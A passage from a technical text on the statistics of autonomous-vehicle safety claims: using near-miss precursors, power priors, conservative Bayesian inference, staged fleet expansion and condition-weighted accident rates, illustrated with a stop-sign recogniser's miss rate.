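Even a consistent count can mislead if precursors and severe accidents have different causes. Knipling argues in *Naturalistic Driving Events* that mixed collections of near misses and minor events do not represent injury and fatal crashes. His Transport Topics opinion piece, *HOS Rulemaking Based on Bad Research Method*, traces the opposite view to the industrial-safety writer H. W. Heinrich, who assumed that minor and serious accidents have the same causes but never studied traffic crashes.

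The 100-Car data partly support the objection. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. An improvement that halved the events in which the driver reacts and left the others unchanged would reduce these near-crashes by 50% but crashes by only 18%. Similarly, a car may brake hard if its recogniser detects a stop sign late, but it won't brake for a sign the recogniser misses entirely. An update that helps the car recognise visible signs earlier would therefore reduce hard braking without preventing collisions at snow-covered signs.

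Defenders of near-miss data reply that crashes and near-crashes still have much in common. A report for NHTSA, the American road safety agency, found that the factors contributing to each generally occurred with related frequencies, but that adding near-crashes to the crash data consistently led to underestimates of risk. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* limits the defence to near-crashes of high or moderate severity. But selecting by severity alone may not be enough. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied extreme value methods to the 100-Car data and found a severe discrepancy involving rear-end near-crashes.

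Separating the events by type is a better answer. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) links severe injuries in automated-vehicle crashes mainly to fast roads and their surroundings, and minor injuries to encounters with other moving road users in ordinary city traffic. It recommends monitoring by scenario instead of counting all events together. A regulator can also act on a dangerous type of event without a conversion factor. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after they had driven through construction zones. Similarly, a threshold on a precursor can serve as an alarm even if nobody knows the collision rate it implies.

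To validate a conversion factor, a developer would fix the factor and the definition of the precursor in advance, then predict the number of collisions of each type for a new city or software version. The developer should compare these predictions with all actual collisions, including those with no preceding precursor. The comparison should cover several software versions, because the claim depends on whether harm falls when precursors fall, and comparing dangerous roads with safe ones cannot show this.

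Some fleets have now driven far enough to test a conversion factor for injuries against a useful number of cases. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used, that distance would produce about 209 reported injuries but only three deaths. With so few deaths, divided among several software versions, a factor for fatal accidents would remain almost untested.

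## Updating a test-based estimate with operating experience

The developer now has two sets of results for the rate at which the recogniser misses stop signs. In the test, it missed 148 of 100,000 signs. Since release, people have checked the recogniser's output for 20,000 signs that the cars encountered, whether or not the monitor raised a flag, and found 40 misses. The developer can combine the two sets with Bayes' theorem, using the test results as the prior and the operating results to update it.

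### Adding the counts

The usual prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of misses and correct readings. A developer who assumes as little as possible sets both to zero before the test, which raises them to 148 and 99,852. The operating results add 40 and 19,960. The posterior mean is then 188/120,000, or about 0.0016.

This calculation treats a test image as exactly as informative about the road as a sign on the road. However, the miss rate in operation was 0.0020, against 0.0015 in the test. Chance alone would produce a gap of this size roughly one time in ten, so it may mean nothing, or the test may have been slightly too easy. A developer who has doubts can count each test as a fraction a of an observation:

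estimated miss rate = (148a + 40) / (100,000a + 20,000)

With a = 0.1, this is 54.8/30,000, or about 0.0018.

| Evidence | Estimated miss rate | Rate that the posterior puts 95% below | Probability that the rate is at most 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.0015 | 0.0017 | 99.995% |
| Operation, with tests at full weight | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | 99.98% |
| Operation, with tests at a tenth | 0.0018 | 0.0023 | 77% |
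| Operation alone | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 52% |

The estimates differ little, but the probability that the recogniser meets the limit falls from near certainty to about even odds. To reach 95%, the developer has to give each test a weight of at least 0.30. (These figures count every miss, flagged or not.)

### Justifying the discount

Statisticians call this discounted prior a power prior, because it raises the likelihood of the earlier data to the power *a*. They developed it mainly for clinical trials, where researchers want to use data from patients in earlier studies. In *From priors to performance*, Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe the prior's approximate effective sample size as the number of earlier observations multiplied by *a*. With *a* set to a tenth, the 100,000 tests therefore count as about 10,000 signs. Chen, Santos and colleagues also warn that borrowing from earlier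 data can bias the result if the old and new data conflict.

The easiest discount to defend is one that corrects for repetition. If the test set contains ten nearly identical frames of each sign, 100,000 images carry about as much information as 10,000 signs, which gives a weight of 0.1. Doubts about whether the test set represents road conditions are harder to turn into a number. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* notes that the weight is difficult to elicit from experts, although it affects how the study performs.

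An analyst can treat the weight a as unknown, give it a prior of its own and let the agreement between test and operation determine its value. But Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, proved that although strong conflict can push the weight towards zero, perfect agreement cannot push it to one, even with unlimited data. If the analyst starts with all weights between zero and one equally probable, perfect agreement raises the average weight from 0.5 to only about 0.6. Pawel and colleagues suggest that this is because the analyst has to estimate how much data sets differ from each other using only two data sets, however large each one is.

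The stop-sign data are no more helpful in choosing the weight, because forty misses in 20,000 signs are only about 1.3 times as probable with a weight of 0.1 as with a weight of 1. The developer therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on the counts. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes two diabetes drugs for which supporting analyses of trials in children borrowed results from adults. The reviewers accepted this because the disease has a similar physiology in both groups, although it progresses differently. For the stop-sign recogniser, the corresponding argument would be that the test used the same camera and software as the cars, and included signs in the proportions in which drivers meet them.

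Discounting test results also doesn't remove the bias from a test known to be too easy. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). Counting each simulated scenario as a tenth of a road scenario gives a combined rate of 3.1%. If the simulator is too mild, this estimate is still too low, though less so than with full weight. The paper proposes using the simulated results only after examining how the two rates are related and establishing, say with 95% probability, that the real rate is no worse than the simulated one.

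The developer should fix the weight given to the test before seeing the operating results, and should publish the weight below which the claim would fail. Here that threshold is 0.30 for a claim held with 95% probability. Readers can then judge the claim by the weight they would give the test, accepting it at 0.5, for example, and rejecting it at 0.1.

### Stating only what the assessor believes

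The shape of the prior hardly matters with 188 misses on record, but it can determine the result when there are none. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states one or two beliefs they can defend rather than a full prior distribution, then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

The idea grew out of a dispute in the early 1990s, when British experts could not agree that the software protecting the Sizewell B nuclear reactor met its target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. Regulators accepted 10⁻³ after a review showed that this was enough for the plant as a whole. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall an informal argument made at the time, that people who are reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴ can safely treat 10⁻³ as true.

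On prior belief alone, the argument works only for an expert who is already almost certain. The expert would need 99.91% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴, because the remaining doubt might concern a system that fails every time. A short period of successful operation rules out such a system. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0005, the worst-case probability of failure on the first demand is 0.0105. Bishop and colleagues calculate that after 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case probability for the next demand falls to 0.00057.

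The same approach works for a bound on the failure rate. Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the recogniser's miss rate is at most ε, and can say nothing more. The developer claims a weaker bound p, larger than ε, and the recogniser then reads N signs without a miss. To find the least favourable prior, take the two parts of the belief in turn:

- The probability θ belongs somewhere between 0 and ε. A clean run is least probable at ε, so putting all of θ there gives the good case the least support from the data.
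- The remaining 1 − θ could lie between ε and p, but there it would help the claim. Above p it counts against the claim, and it survives a clean run best if it lies just above p.

Bayes' theorem then gives

posterior confidence = θ(1 − ε)ᴺ / [θ(1 − ε)ᴺ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᴺ]

Suppose θ is 0.9, ε is 0.0002 and the target p is 0.002. A recogniser with failure rate ε has a 74% chance of reading 1,500 signs without a miss, and one with a failure rate just above p has a 5% chance. Weighting these chances by θ and 1 − θ gives a posterior confidence of 0.667/(0.667 + 0.005), or about 0.993. The next table shows how much this depends on θ.

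| Prior belief θ | Confidence after 1,500 clean signs | Clean signs needed for 95% | Clean signs needed for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.3% | 415 | 3,892 |
| 0.5 | 93.7% | 1,634 | 5,112 |
| 0.1 | 62.4% | 2,854 | 6,331 |

The classical test, which uses no prior belief, needs 1,497 and 4,601 signs for confidence levels of 95% and 99.99%.

If the developer claims the same bound that the assessor already believes (p = ε), both parts of the prior sit at practically the same miss rate, so the two likelihoods cancel and the confidence stays at θ no matter how many signs the recogniser reads correctly. For a claim below ε, the worst-case confidence is zero, so the assessor needs a stronger prior belief to support it. Claims slightly above ε can be supported but need much more evidence. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% that the miss rate is at most 0.00022 takes about 37,000 signs without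 a miss, compared with about 13,600 in the classical test.

### An imperfect monitor and a single miss

The formula assumes that somebody would have noticed every miss. If the only witness is a monitor with detection rate s, a recogniser with miss rate x produces a detection with probability sx per sign, so sx replaces x in the likelihood:

posterior confidence = θ(1 − sε)ᴺ / [θ(1 − sε)ᴺ + (1 − θ)(1 − sp)ᴺ]

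If the monitor catches 30% of misses (s = 0.3), the developer needs about 5,000 signs without a detection to reach the 0.993 confidence that 1,500 fully checked signs gave. If it catches none (s = 0), the confidence stays at θ however many signs the system reads. Using a lower bound on s is cautious, provided the monitor catches the same share of misses in a good recogniser as in a bad one.

A confirmed miss lowers confidence much more here than in the classical test. A recogniser that never misses cannot have produced it, so the least favourable prior now puts the good case near a miss rate of zero, where the observed miss is least probable. Unless the assessor can exclude rates near zero, the worst-case confidence falls to zero. If they believe that every real recogniser misses at least one sign in a million, one miss in 1,500 signs reduces the confidence from 99.3% to about 8%. A uniform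 prior would give 80%.

This result seems absurd, since most engineers would call a recogniser with one miss in 1,500 fairly good. Salako and Muhammad (2025) defend such results in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, arguing that the results show which unfavourable possibilities the assessor's evidence has not ruled out. The assessor can address this by stating more beliefs, for example a probability that the rate lies between 0.0001 and 0.0002.

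More cautious assumptions can require much more evidence. To be 99% sure that software will handle the next 46 demands, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without failure. In one example, an assessor who keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, needs 46,861. If there is one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

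A prior is conservative only for the question it was derived to answer. After 1,500 clean signs, with θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0002, the prior that maximises the expected miss rate places the remaining 0.1 of probability at a miss rate of about 0.0009. An analyst who reused this prior for the claim "at most 0.002" would report 100% confidence instead of 99.3%, because the prior places no probability above 0.002. In their 2020 paper on operational testing, Zhao and colleagues show that the system looks better than it should whether a prior derived for the expected rate is reused for a confidence claim or the reverse.

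Beliefs of this kind can also produce a discount. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to new conditions, which an assessor is 90% confident are no more dangerous than the old ones. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios under the old conditions replace about 120 under the new ones, a weight of 0.12. Because this weight comes from beliefs that a critic can examine separately, it is easier to dispute than a value of a chosen directly. The weight falls as scenarios under the old conditions accumulate, because each one adds less than the last.

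### Results for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to this question. Their prior belief concerns an engineering goal of one death in about 9 billion miles, a hundredth of the human death rate.

| Method | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Classical test, 95% confidence level | 275 million |
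| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 0.9, 95% probability | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 0.1, 95% probability | 476 million |

The reduction to 69 million miles is less impressive than it looks, because most of the confidence comes from whatever evidence supports θ. An assessor with θ = 0.9 was already 90% sure of a much stronger claim before any driving, and the driving only raises this to 95% for a weaker one.

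Modest targets require little driving. With θ = 0.9 and a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 miles. The classical calculation requires two to three times as many failure-free miles.

Deaths change the result drastically. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, with one death on record, supporting a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.88 billion miles with θ = 0.9, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The larger number also depends heavily on the assumption that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the least favourable prior puts all of θ at this floor. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles. Few people could say which floor is right, so the method is much more convincing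 for records without failures than for records with a few.

After one death, the additional distance a company's cars must drive to restore its earlier claim depends on how far they had already driven. For very long records, this additional distance approaches one divided by the engineering goal, or about 9 billion miles in this example.

The calculations also assume that miles are independent and that neither the roads nor the software change. Popov, another software-reliability researcher, has criticised the method's treatment of operating conditions. Miles driven by an earlier version of the software count only with a further argument about the update.

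### Expanding operation in stages

Autonomous vehicle companies start with a few vehicles and add more while nothing goes wrong, rather than driving 69 million miles before carrying the first passenger. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how much expansion a clean record justifies. In place of the failure rate, it uses the probability that the next stage will pass without a mishap, which a regulator has to judge anyway.

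In the simplest case, the assessor gives a probability P that the self-driving function has no dangerous faults at all and will never cause a mishap. Let u be the chance that a faulty vehicle would have survived the operation so far, and let the next stage be r times as long as everything before it. After a clean record, the probability of a mishap in the next stage is

(1 − P) · u · (1 − uʳ) / [P + (1 − P) · u]

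If the fault causes frequent mishaps, u is close to zero and the fault would already have caused one. If mishaps are very rare, u is close to one and the next stage will probably pass without one. The risk is highest between these extremes. For P = 0.9 and r = 5, it peaks at 6% when u ≈ 0.69. After a year without a mishap, we can therefore have at least 94% confidence that a vehicle will run for another five vehicle-years without one. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* continues the example. If those five also pass without a mishap, the total of six supports 30 more.

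If P really is 0.9, the chance of any mishap over the fleet's whole life is at most 10%, however many stages there are, so the risks of successive stages don't simply add up. But a fault that appears at a late stage is present in many more vehicles. Strigini notes that the manufacturer still bears the risk of being badly wrong and having to ground or recall the fleet.

The required P depends on how ambitious the next step is. For 95% confidence in a stage without mishaps, Bishop and colleagues give these values:

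| Length of the next stage compared with the past | Prior probability P needed |
|---|---|
| 0.04 times | 7% |
| 0.2 times | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

These lengths are measured in vehicle-years, so a growing fleet reaches them sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet's total operation grows with the square of the time since production began. If the fleet may run five times as much as it already has, its total can grow to six times its current size, which happens at √6 ≈ 2.45 times the production time so far. After one year of production, the clean record therefore covers only about another year and a half.

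Bishop and colleagues simulate a fleet of special-purpose vehicles for a restricted site. Five vehicles run for two years, and then the factory adds ten a month. When the additions begin, the period for which the company has 95% confidence drops to ten months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months. A regulator can therefore limit the risk by controlling how fast the fleet grows, without knowing the failure rate.

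For an ordinary car on public roads, nobody can believe that the software is free of faults. The assessor may still believe that accidents are rare enough to ignore over a short period. In one example, they have 80% confidence that the car causes at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and want 90% confidence that the next stage of driving will be free of accidents. This allows each stage to include three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. The resulting 13 vehicle-months support 39 more, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the possibility of accidents at the assumed rate can be ignored for about the first 100 vehicle-months, because even one accident per 100 million kilometres gives only a 1% chance of an accident over that distance.

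This version of the method allows no further operation after a single mishap. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong sign that something is wrong. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if its cars are acceptably safe, and Bishop and colleagues leave the transition to a phase where accidents are expected to future work.

The scheme could not apply to the stop-sign recogniser's misses, because the target allows one miss in 500 signs. It could apply only to collisions, where the vehicle's other barriers might justify a substantial P.

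### The objection that the prior belief is only opinion

The obvious weakness of this method is its reliance on θ, or on P in the staged version. Raising θ from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the required mileage from 476 million to 69 million, so a company that wants to launch has an incentive to choose 0.9. Engineers have also been wrongly confident in their systems. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose control system was certain to destroy it.

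They reply that the method "does not create evidence out of thin air". Putting even one vehicle on the road already assumes some confidence in its safety, and people must state how much to do the calculation. The calculation also shows when the conclusion merely repeats the assumption. In the last row of the table, 95% confidence in the distant future requires 95% confidence at the start. For a stage as long as the past, 82% is enough, so the clean record adds some confidence in that case.

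Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to estimate θ. The assessor could take similar systems that passed similar verification, find the share that turned out to have no safety faults after long use, and lower that figure somewhat to be prudent. They expect this to work best for simple safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by established methods. How much confidence a given body of evidence justifies is still an open problem, which Salako and Muhammad also list as future work.

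The reply works against anyone who prefers ordinary Bayesian analysis, which needs a full prior distribution instead of the single number θ. It is weaker against someone who prefers the classical test, which doesn't use θ at all, but even that critic can use part of the result. In the stop-sign example, 1,500 clean signs multiply the odds in favour of the good case by about 15, whatever θ is. Odds of nine to one become 134 to one, and even odds become 15 to one. The developer can publish this factor and let readers supply their own θ. Any reader whose θ is 0.56 or higher will end with a probability above 95% for the good case.

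The developer should not derive θ from test results that they could count directly. Under a uniform prior, about 11,500 test signs with no misses give a 90% probability that the miss rate is at most 0.0002, and only about a one in ten billion probability that it exceeds 0.002. Reducing these results to θ = 0.9 discards most of this information, and also adding them to N would count them twice. If the test signs follow the operating profile, the developer should count them in N. They should use θ only for evidence that they cannot count as demands, such as the system's design and the record of comparable systems.

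For learned components, that record is short. Checking whether "90% confident" is accurate would require dozens of recognisers with this rating, each used enough to show how often it really misses signs.

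## Accounting for different operating conditions

The 40 misses among 20,000 checked signs give a pooled miss rate of 0.0020, but this figure doesn't show where the misses occurred. Suppose the cars passed 19,000 of the signs by day, with 19 misses, and 1,000 at night, with 21. The recogniser then misses 0.001 of signs by day and 0.021 at night. If the operator adds an evening service and a fifth of all signs now come at night, the overall rate becomes

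0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.021 = 0.005

This is two and a half times the target, although the recogniser is as good as before. The calculation uses the same weighted sum as for reweighted tests, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where each weight is a condition's share of operation. The pooled rate can also improve while the recogniser gets worse. For example, if an update raised the two rates to 0.0012 and 0.025, and the share of night signs fell from 5% to 1%, the pooled rate would drop from 0.0020 to 0.0014.

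### A clean record that raises the expected accident rate

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, builds an example in which accident-free driving makes an automated car look more dangerous. The car's operating scope has five conditions, and each has a beta prior for its accident rate per mile. The prior for condition 1, the worst, is Beta(2, 299), which works like a record of two accidents in 301 miles. (These rates are far higher than those of real cars.)

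The operating profile is also uncertain. Popov describes it with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories and has one count per condition. The counts start at 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10. The assessor therefore expects 10% of miles to fall in condition 1, and the prior has the same weight as data from 100 miles of driving.

Five cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident. Each mile adds one to the profile's count for the condition it was driven in, and one accident-free mile to that condition's record. For condition 1, the expected share of miles rises from 10/100 to 137/600, and the expected accident rate falls from 2/301 to 2/428.

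| Condition | Miles driven | Expected rate before | Expected rate after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 0.0066 | 0.0047 | 10% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 123 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 10% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 109 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 40% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 76 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | 30% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 65 | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Overall | 500 | 0.00229 | 0.00245 | | |

The accident rate falls in every condition, but the overall rate rises by about 7% because the change in profile outweighs these improvements. The accident-free miles would have lowered the overall rate to 0.00195 if the profile had stayed the same, while the change in profile alone would have raised it to 0.0031.

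The size of this effect depends on how far 500 miles should revise the profile. The Dirichlet calculation treats each mile as an independent draw, but a car that drives into heavy rain usually stays in it for a while, so 500 miles contain much less information about the mix of conditions than 500 independent draws would. If they count as only 50 independent draws for the profile, the expected accident rate falls slightly, to 0.0022. The test drivers may also have sought out difficult roads. In that case, the developer should use the miles to update only the accident rates, not the profile.

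### Comparison with pooled and conservative methods

A pooled calculation starts from the same prior for the overall rate and adds 500 accident-free miles, regardless of where the cars drove them. The expected rate then falls to about 0.0020. Popov compares the methods by the probability, under each one, that the overall rate is below a limit. The last row of the table is a correction.

| | Rate at most 0.002 | Rate at most 0.003 |
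|---|---|---|
| Before driving | 41% | 82% |
| Condition by condition | 36% | 76% |
| Pooled | 56% | 91% |
| Conservative Bayesian, as published | 54% | 93% |
| Conservative Bayesian, corrected | 41% | 82% |

The published 93% cannot be right, because it is more favourable than the pooled result. The pooled result comes from one of the priors that fit the assessor's belief, and a worst case over all those priors cannot be more favourable than the result from any one of them. The assessor has 82% confidence that the rate is at most 0.003, but the calculation places that 82% at a rate of 0.001, where a clean run is more likely. The 54% has the same error. When a claim is the same as what the assessor already believes, clean driving leaves the worst-case confidence unchanged, which gives the corrected row.

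Popov's main point still holds after the correction, because the conservative method still gives more confidence than the condition-by-condition calculation. The conservative method uses the least favourable prior for a single failure rate, and no such prior can account for a car that starts to encounter harder conditions.

The pattern reverses after accidents. If one car in the example instead has an accident in each of conditions 1 and 2, the conservative probability that the rate is at most 0.002 drops to 0.00003. As with a single miss, the least favourable prior puts the good case at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, here one accident in 100,000 miles. Raising this floor to one in 10,000 miles would increase the probability about a hundredfold, to 0.003.

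For comparison, Popov lists confidence values of 0.56 for the pooled method and 0.34 for the condition-by-condition method. Both are too high, and the first is the same as the value for no accidents. Recalculating gives roughly 0.3 and 0.12. Two accidents in 500 miles should therefore reduce confidence considerably under any method, but the conservative result is thousands of times lower than the other two. Popov reasonably doubts that an assessor could use the conservative result.

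### When pooling is sound

A pooled method requires only that each mile be a random draw from one fixed mix of conditions, although Popov argues that it implicitly assumes the same accident risk on every mile. With a fixed mix, the chance of an accident on each mile is Σ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of miles driven in condition i and pᵢ is the accident risk per mile in that condition. Dividing accidents by miles estimates this sum, and the estimate holds for any future operation with the same mix. The mix changes in the five-condition example, where the prior assumes 10% of driving is in condition 1 but the cars drove 25% of their miles there.

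Whether a fleet's mix of operating conditions stays the same is an empirical question. Popov concedes that the average profile of a large fleet may be stable, but considers this unlikely early in deployment, when companies choose where to drive and add new areas. A developer could pool the accident data and track the profile separately with safety performance indicators. Popov asks why anyone who has collected data on the profile would leave them out of the calculation. In a keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026), he calls ignoring the profile "simply a poor practice".

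The detailed calculation needs assumptions of its own. It treats the accident rates in the five conditions as independent, so a million clean miles on motorways would not change the estimate for city streets. Pooling, at the other extreme, counts every mile equally for all conditions. The truth is probably in between, since a single software fault can cause accidents in several conditions. Popov suggests modelling the dependence with copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together, but leaves open how to choose their parameters.

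For the stop-sign recogniser, a pooled bound is acceptable if the developer can show that the recorded mix of operating conditions matches the mix in the claim. Otherwise, the developer has to weight the rates by condition.

### Claims about a fleet and about a single car

Even if a fleet's average operating profile is stable, individual cars can have very different profiles. A car used for commuting through a snowy valley has a higher failure rate than the fleet average, and its passengers bear that risk. But a single car covers too few miles to establish its own failure rate.

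*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) proposes that the manufacturer add up miles and accidents from all cars to estimate the accident rate in each condition, and that each car weight these rates by its own record of where it drives.

In the accident-free example, car 1 drove only 7 of its 100 miles in the worst condition, while car 3 drove 45. Applying the fleet's accident rate for each condition to each car's own share of miles in that condition gives expected rates of 0.0019 per mile for car 1 and 0.0026 for car 3, compared with 0.00245 for the fleet. If the limit were 0.0025, the fleet would meet it but car 3 would not. An estimate based only on car 3's own 100 miles would be 0.0030, because it drove so few miles in each condition.

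A manufacturer could use such results to warn the owners of particular cars instead of recalling all of them. It could also estimate the accident rate in a new city before deploying cars there, by applying the known rates to the profile it expects. Only conditions with too little evidence would then need more road testing. The method cannot help with conditions the fleet has never driven in, such as a polar winter.

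So far, these benefits have been shown only in invented examples. Popov looked for real data in accident databases from the United States, Britain and Germany, but none seemed detailed enough.

An average also allows a developer to neglect rare conditions. Popov notes that a rational assessor might work on the conditions that make up most of the driving and leave a high risk in unusual ones. The developer can prevent this by claiming a separate limit for each condition, but that takes far more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.002 in each of five conditions, the developer needs about 2,300 signs per condition with no misses, or 11,500 in total, compared with 1,497 for one pooled claim.

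### When the condition itself is uncertain

These calculations assume that the condition for each mile or sign is known. In practice, a car infers rain or fog from its sensors and can be wrong. CUBICS, the framework by Herd and colleagues, accounts for this uncertainty. It divides the operating scope into situations, such as the eight combinations of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night, and counts successes and failures in each.

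When the car's sensors can't identify the situation with certainty, CUBICS splits the observation between the possible situations. If the sensors give an 80% probability of one situation and 20% of another, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count of the first and 0.2 to that of the second. CUBICS splits successes the same way.

This rule is simple, but it ignores what a failure reveals about the situation. Suppose the recogniser misses 0.001 of signs in clear weather and 0.05 in fog, and the sensors put the probability of clear weather at 80%. By Bayes' theorem, a miss then has a 93% chance of having happened in fog, yet CUBICS assigns only 20% of it to fog. If every image were this ambiguous, the estimated miss rate would be 0.011 for both situations, which is about eleven times the true rate in clear weather and about a fifth of the true rate in fog. A developer can reduce the error by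 also using the current failure-rate estimates to divide each observation between the situations.

Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on a neural network that detects objects in road images. They used a public collection of images labeled by weather and time of day, and measured recall, the share of people in the images that the network found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
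|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The network found 5 of 22 people in fog, a recall of 0.227. The estimate is 0.250 because the prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Even with so few cases, the 95% interval is only about 0.08 to 0.45, so the network is very probably worse in fog. The interval would be wider if several of the 22 people appeared in the same image. Herd and colleagues recommend more testing in fog or keeping the system out of it.

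Fog at dawn or dusk barely affects overall recall because fewer than one in a thousand of the people appear in those conditions. If one in ten did, overall recall would fall from 0.653 to about 0.61.

When CUBICS weights the situations by their frequency in the same images, the result is necessarily the pooled recall of 0.653, but the reported uncertainty is about 21 times as large. Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident, but this doesn't follow for future driving with the same mix of situations. Situations with few cases have wide error margins but also little weight, and standard statistics gives the pooled and weighted estimates the same standard error of about 0.003. The additional uncertainty must come from the framework's rule for combining situations. The pooled estimate is overconfident only if the mix changes or the cases are not independent.

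### Misclassified conditions

Sorting data into the wrong condition distorts estimates most for conditions with few data. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-daytime results into other situations to simulate a faulty weather classifier. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, changed moderately, but even a small amount of misplaced data changed the estimate for fog.

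If only 1% of the clear-daytime cases in the table are wrongly recorded as fog, they add about 28 successes and 15 failures to the fog cases, and estimated recall in fog doubles from 0.25 to 0.51. The uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, because Herd and colleagues define it as 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases. This contradicts their statement that uncertainty increases with such errors, and it means the developer gets a wrong estimate that looks more precise. The developer should therefore have people check the recorded condition for every case in a rare situation, which is practical because there are so few.

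Dividing operating conditions more finely leaves less data for each situation. Ten features of the environment with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations, most of them with hardly any data. In the test by Herd and colleagues, the situation "truck on a foggy night" occurred once, and the network missed the truck. The estimated recall of one third for that situation comes almost entirely from the prior. Coarse divisions, however, can combine easy and hard cases, such as pedestrians in light and dark clothing at night.

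### Re-estimating test results from unlabelled data

A developer can also adjust for a new mix without defining conditions, by reweighting the labelled tests again to match current use. This is called importance weighting, and unlabelled operating images are enough to estimate the weights.

Real images differ in many ways at once, so developers usually estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell test images from operating images. If the two sets are equally large and this classifier gives odds of three to one that an image comes from operation, the image gets a weight of 3. According to *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022), estimates weighted this way are inefficient even when the model for the weights is correct. For example, if night signs make up 10% of 10,000 tests but 30% of operation, the unequal weights make the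 tests only as informative as about 6,900 equally weighted ones.

The method assumes covariate shift, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Under this assumption, the frequencies of inputs may change, but the relation between an input and its right answer must stay the same.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel, partly from how much they listen. In one scenario, more customers actually listen less. In another, a failed data join (a step that combines two tables) records zero listening for a random half of the customers. The table lists the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

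| What changed | No correction | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The data join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting works almost perfectly when customers' behaviour changes, but does more harm than good when a failed data join records zero listening for active customers. In the old data, customers with zero listening were inactive and likely to cancel. After the join fails, many customers with a recorded zero are still listening every day. Because there are more zeros, importance weighting gives more weight to the old inactive customers, whose answers no longer apply. Optimal transport assumes that the recorded inputs changed while the right answers stayed the same, so it works when the join fails but not when behaviour changes.

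Leest and colleagues recommend recording what happens inside the data pipeline, for example whether each join succeeded. If a step fails, the developer can then reproduce the fault on labelled test data and calculate the importance weights only from inputs that the fault didn't affect. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments. For the stop-sign recogniser, the equivalent would be to log when a lens is dirty, add the same dirt to labelled test images and reweight those images for the weather.

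### Using the model's own confidence

Other methods use the confidence that a classifier attaches to each answer. If answers with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, the average confidence over unlabelled data estimates accuracy. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the developer first has to calibrate them on labelled data.

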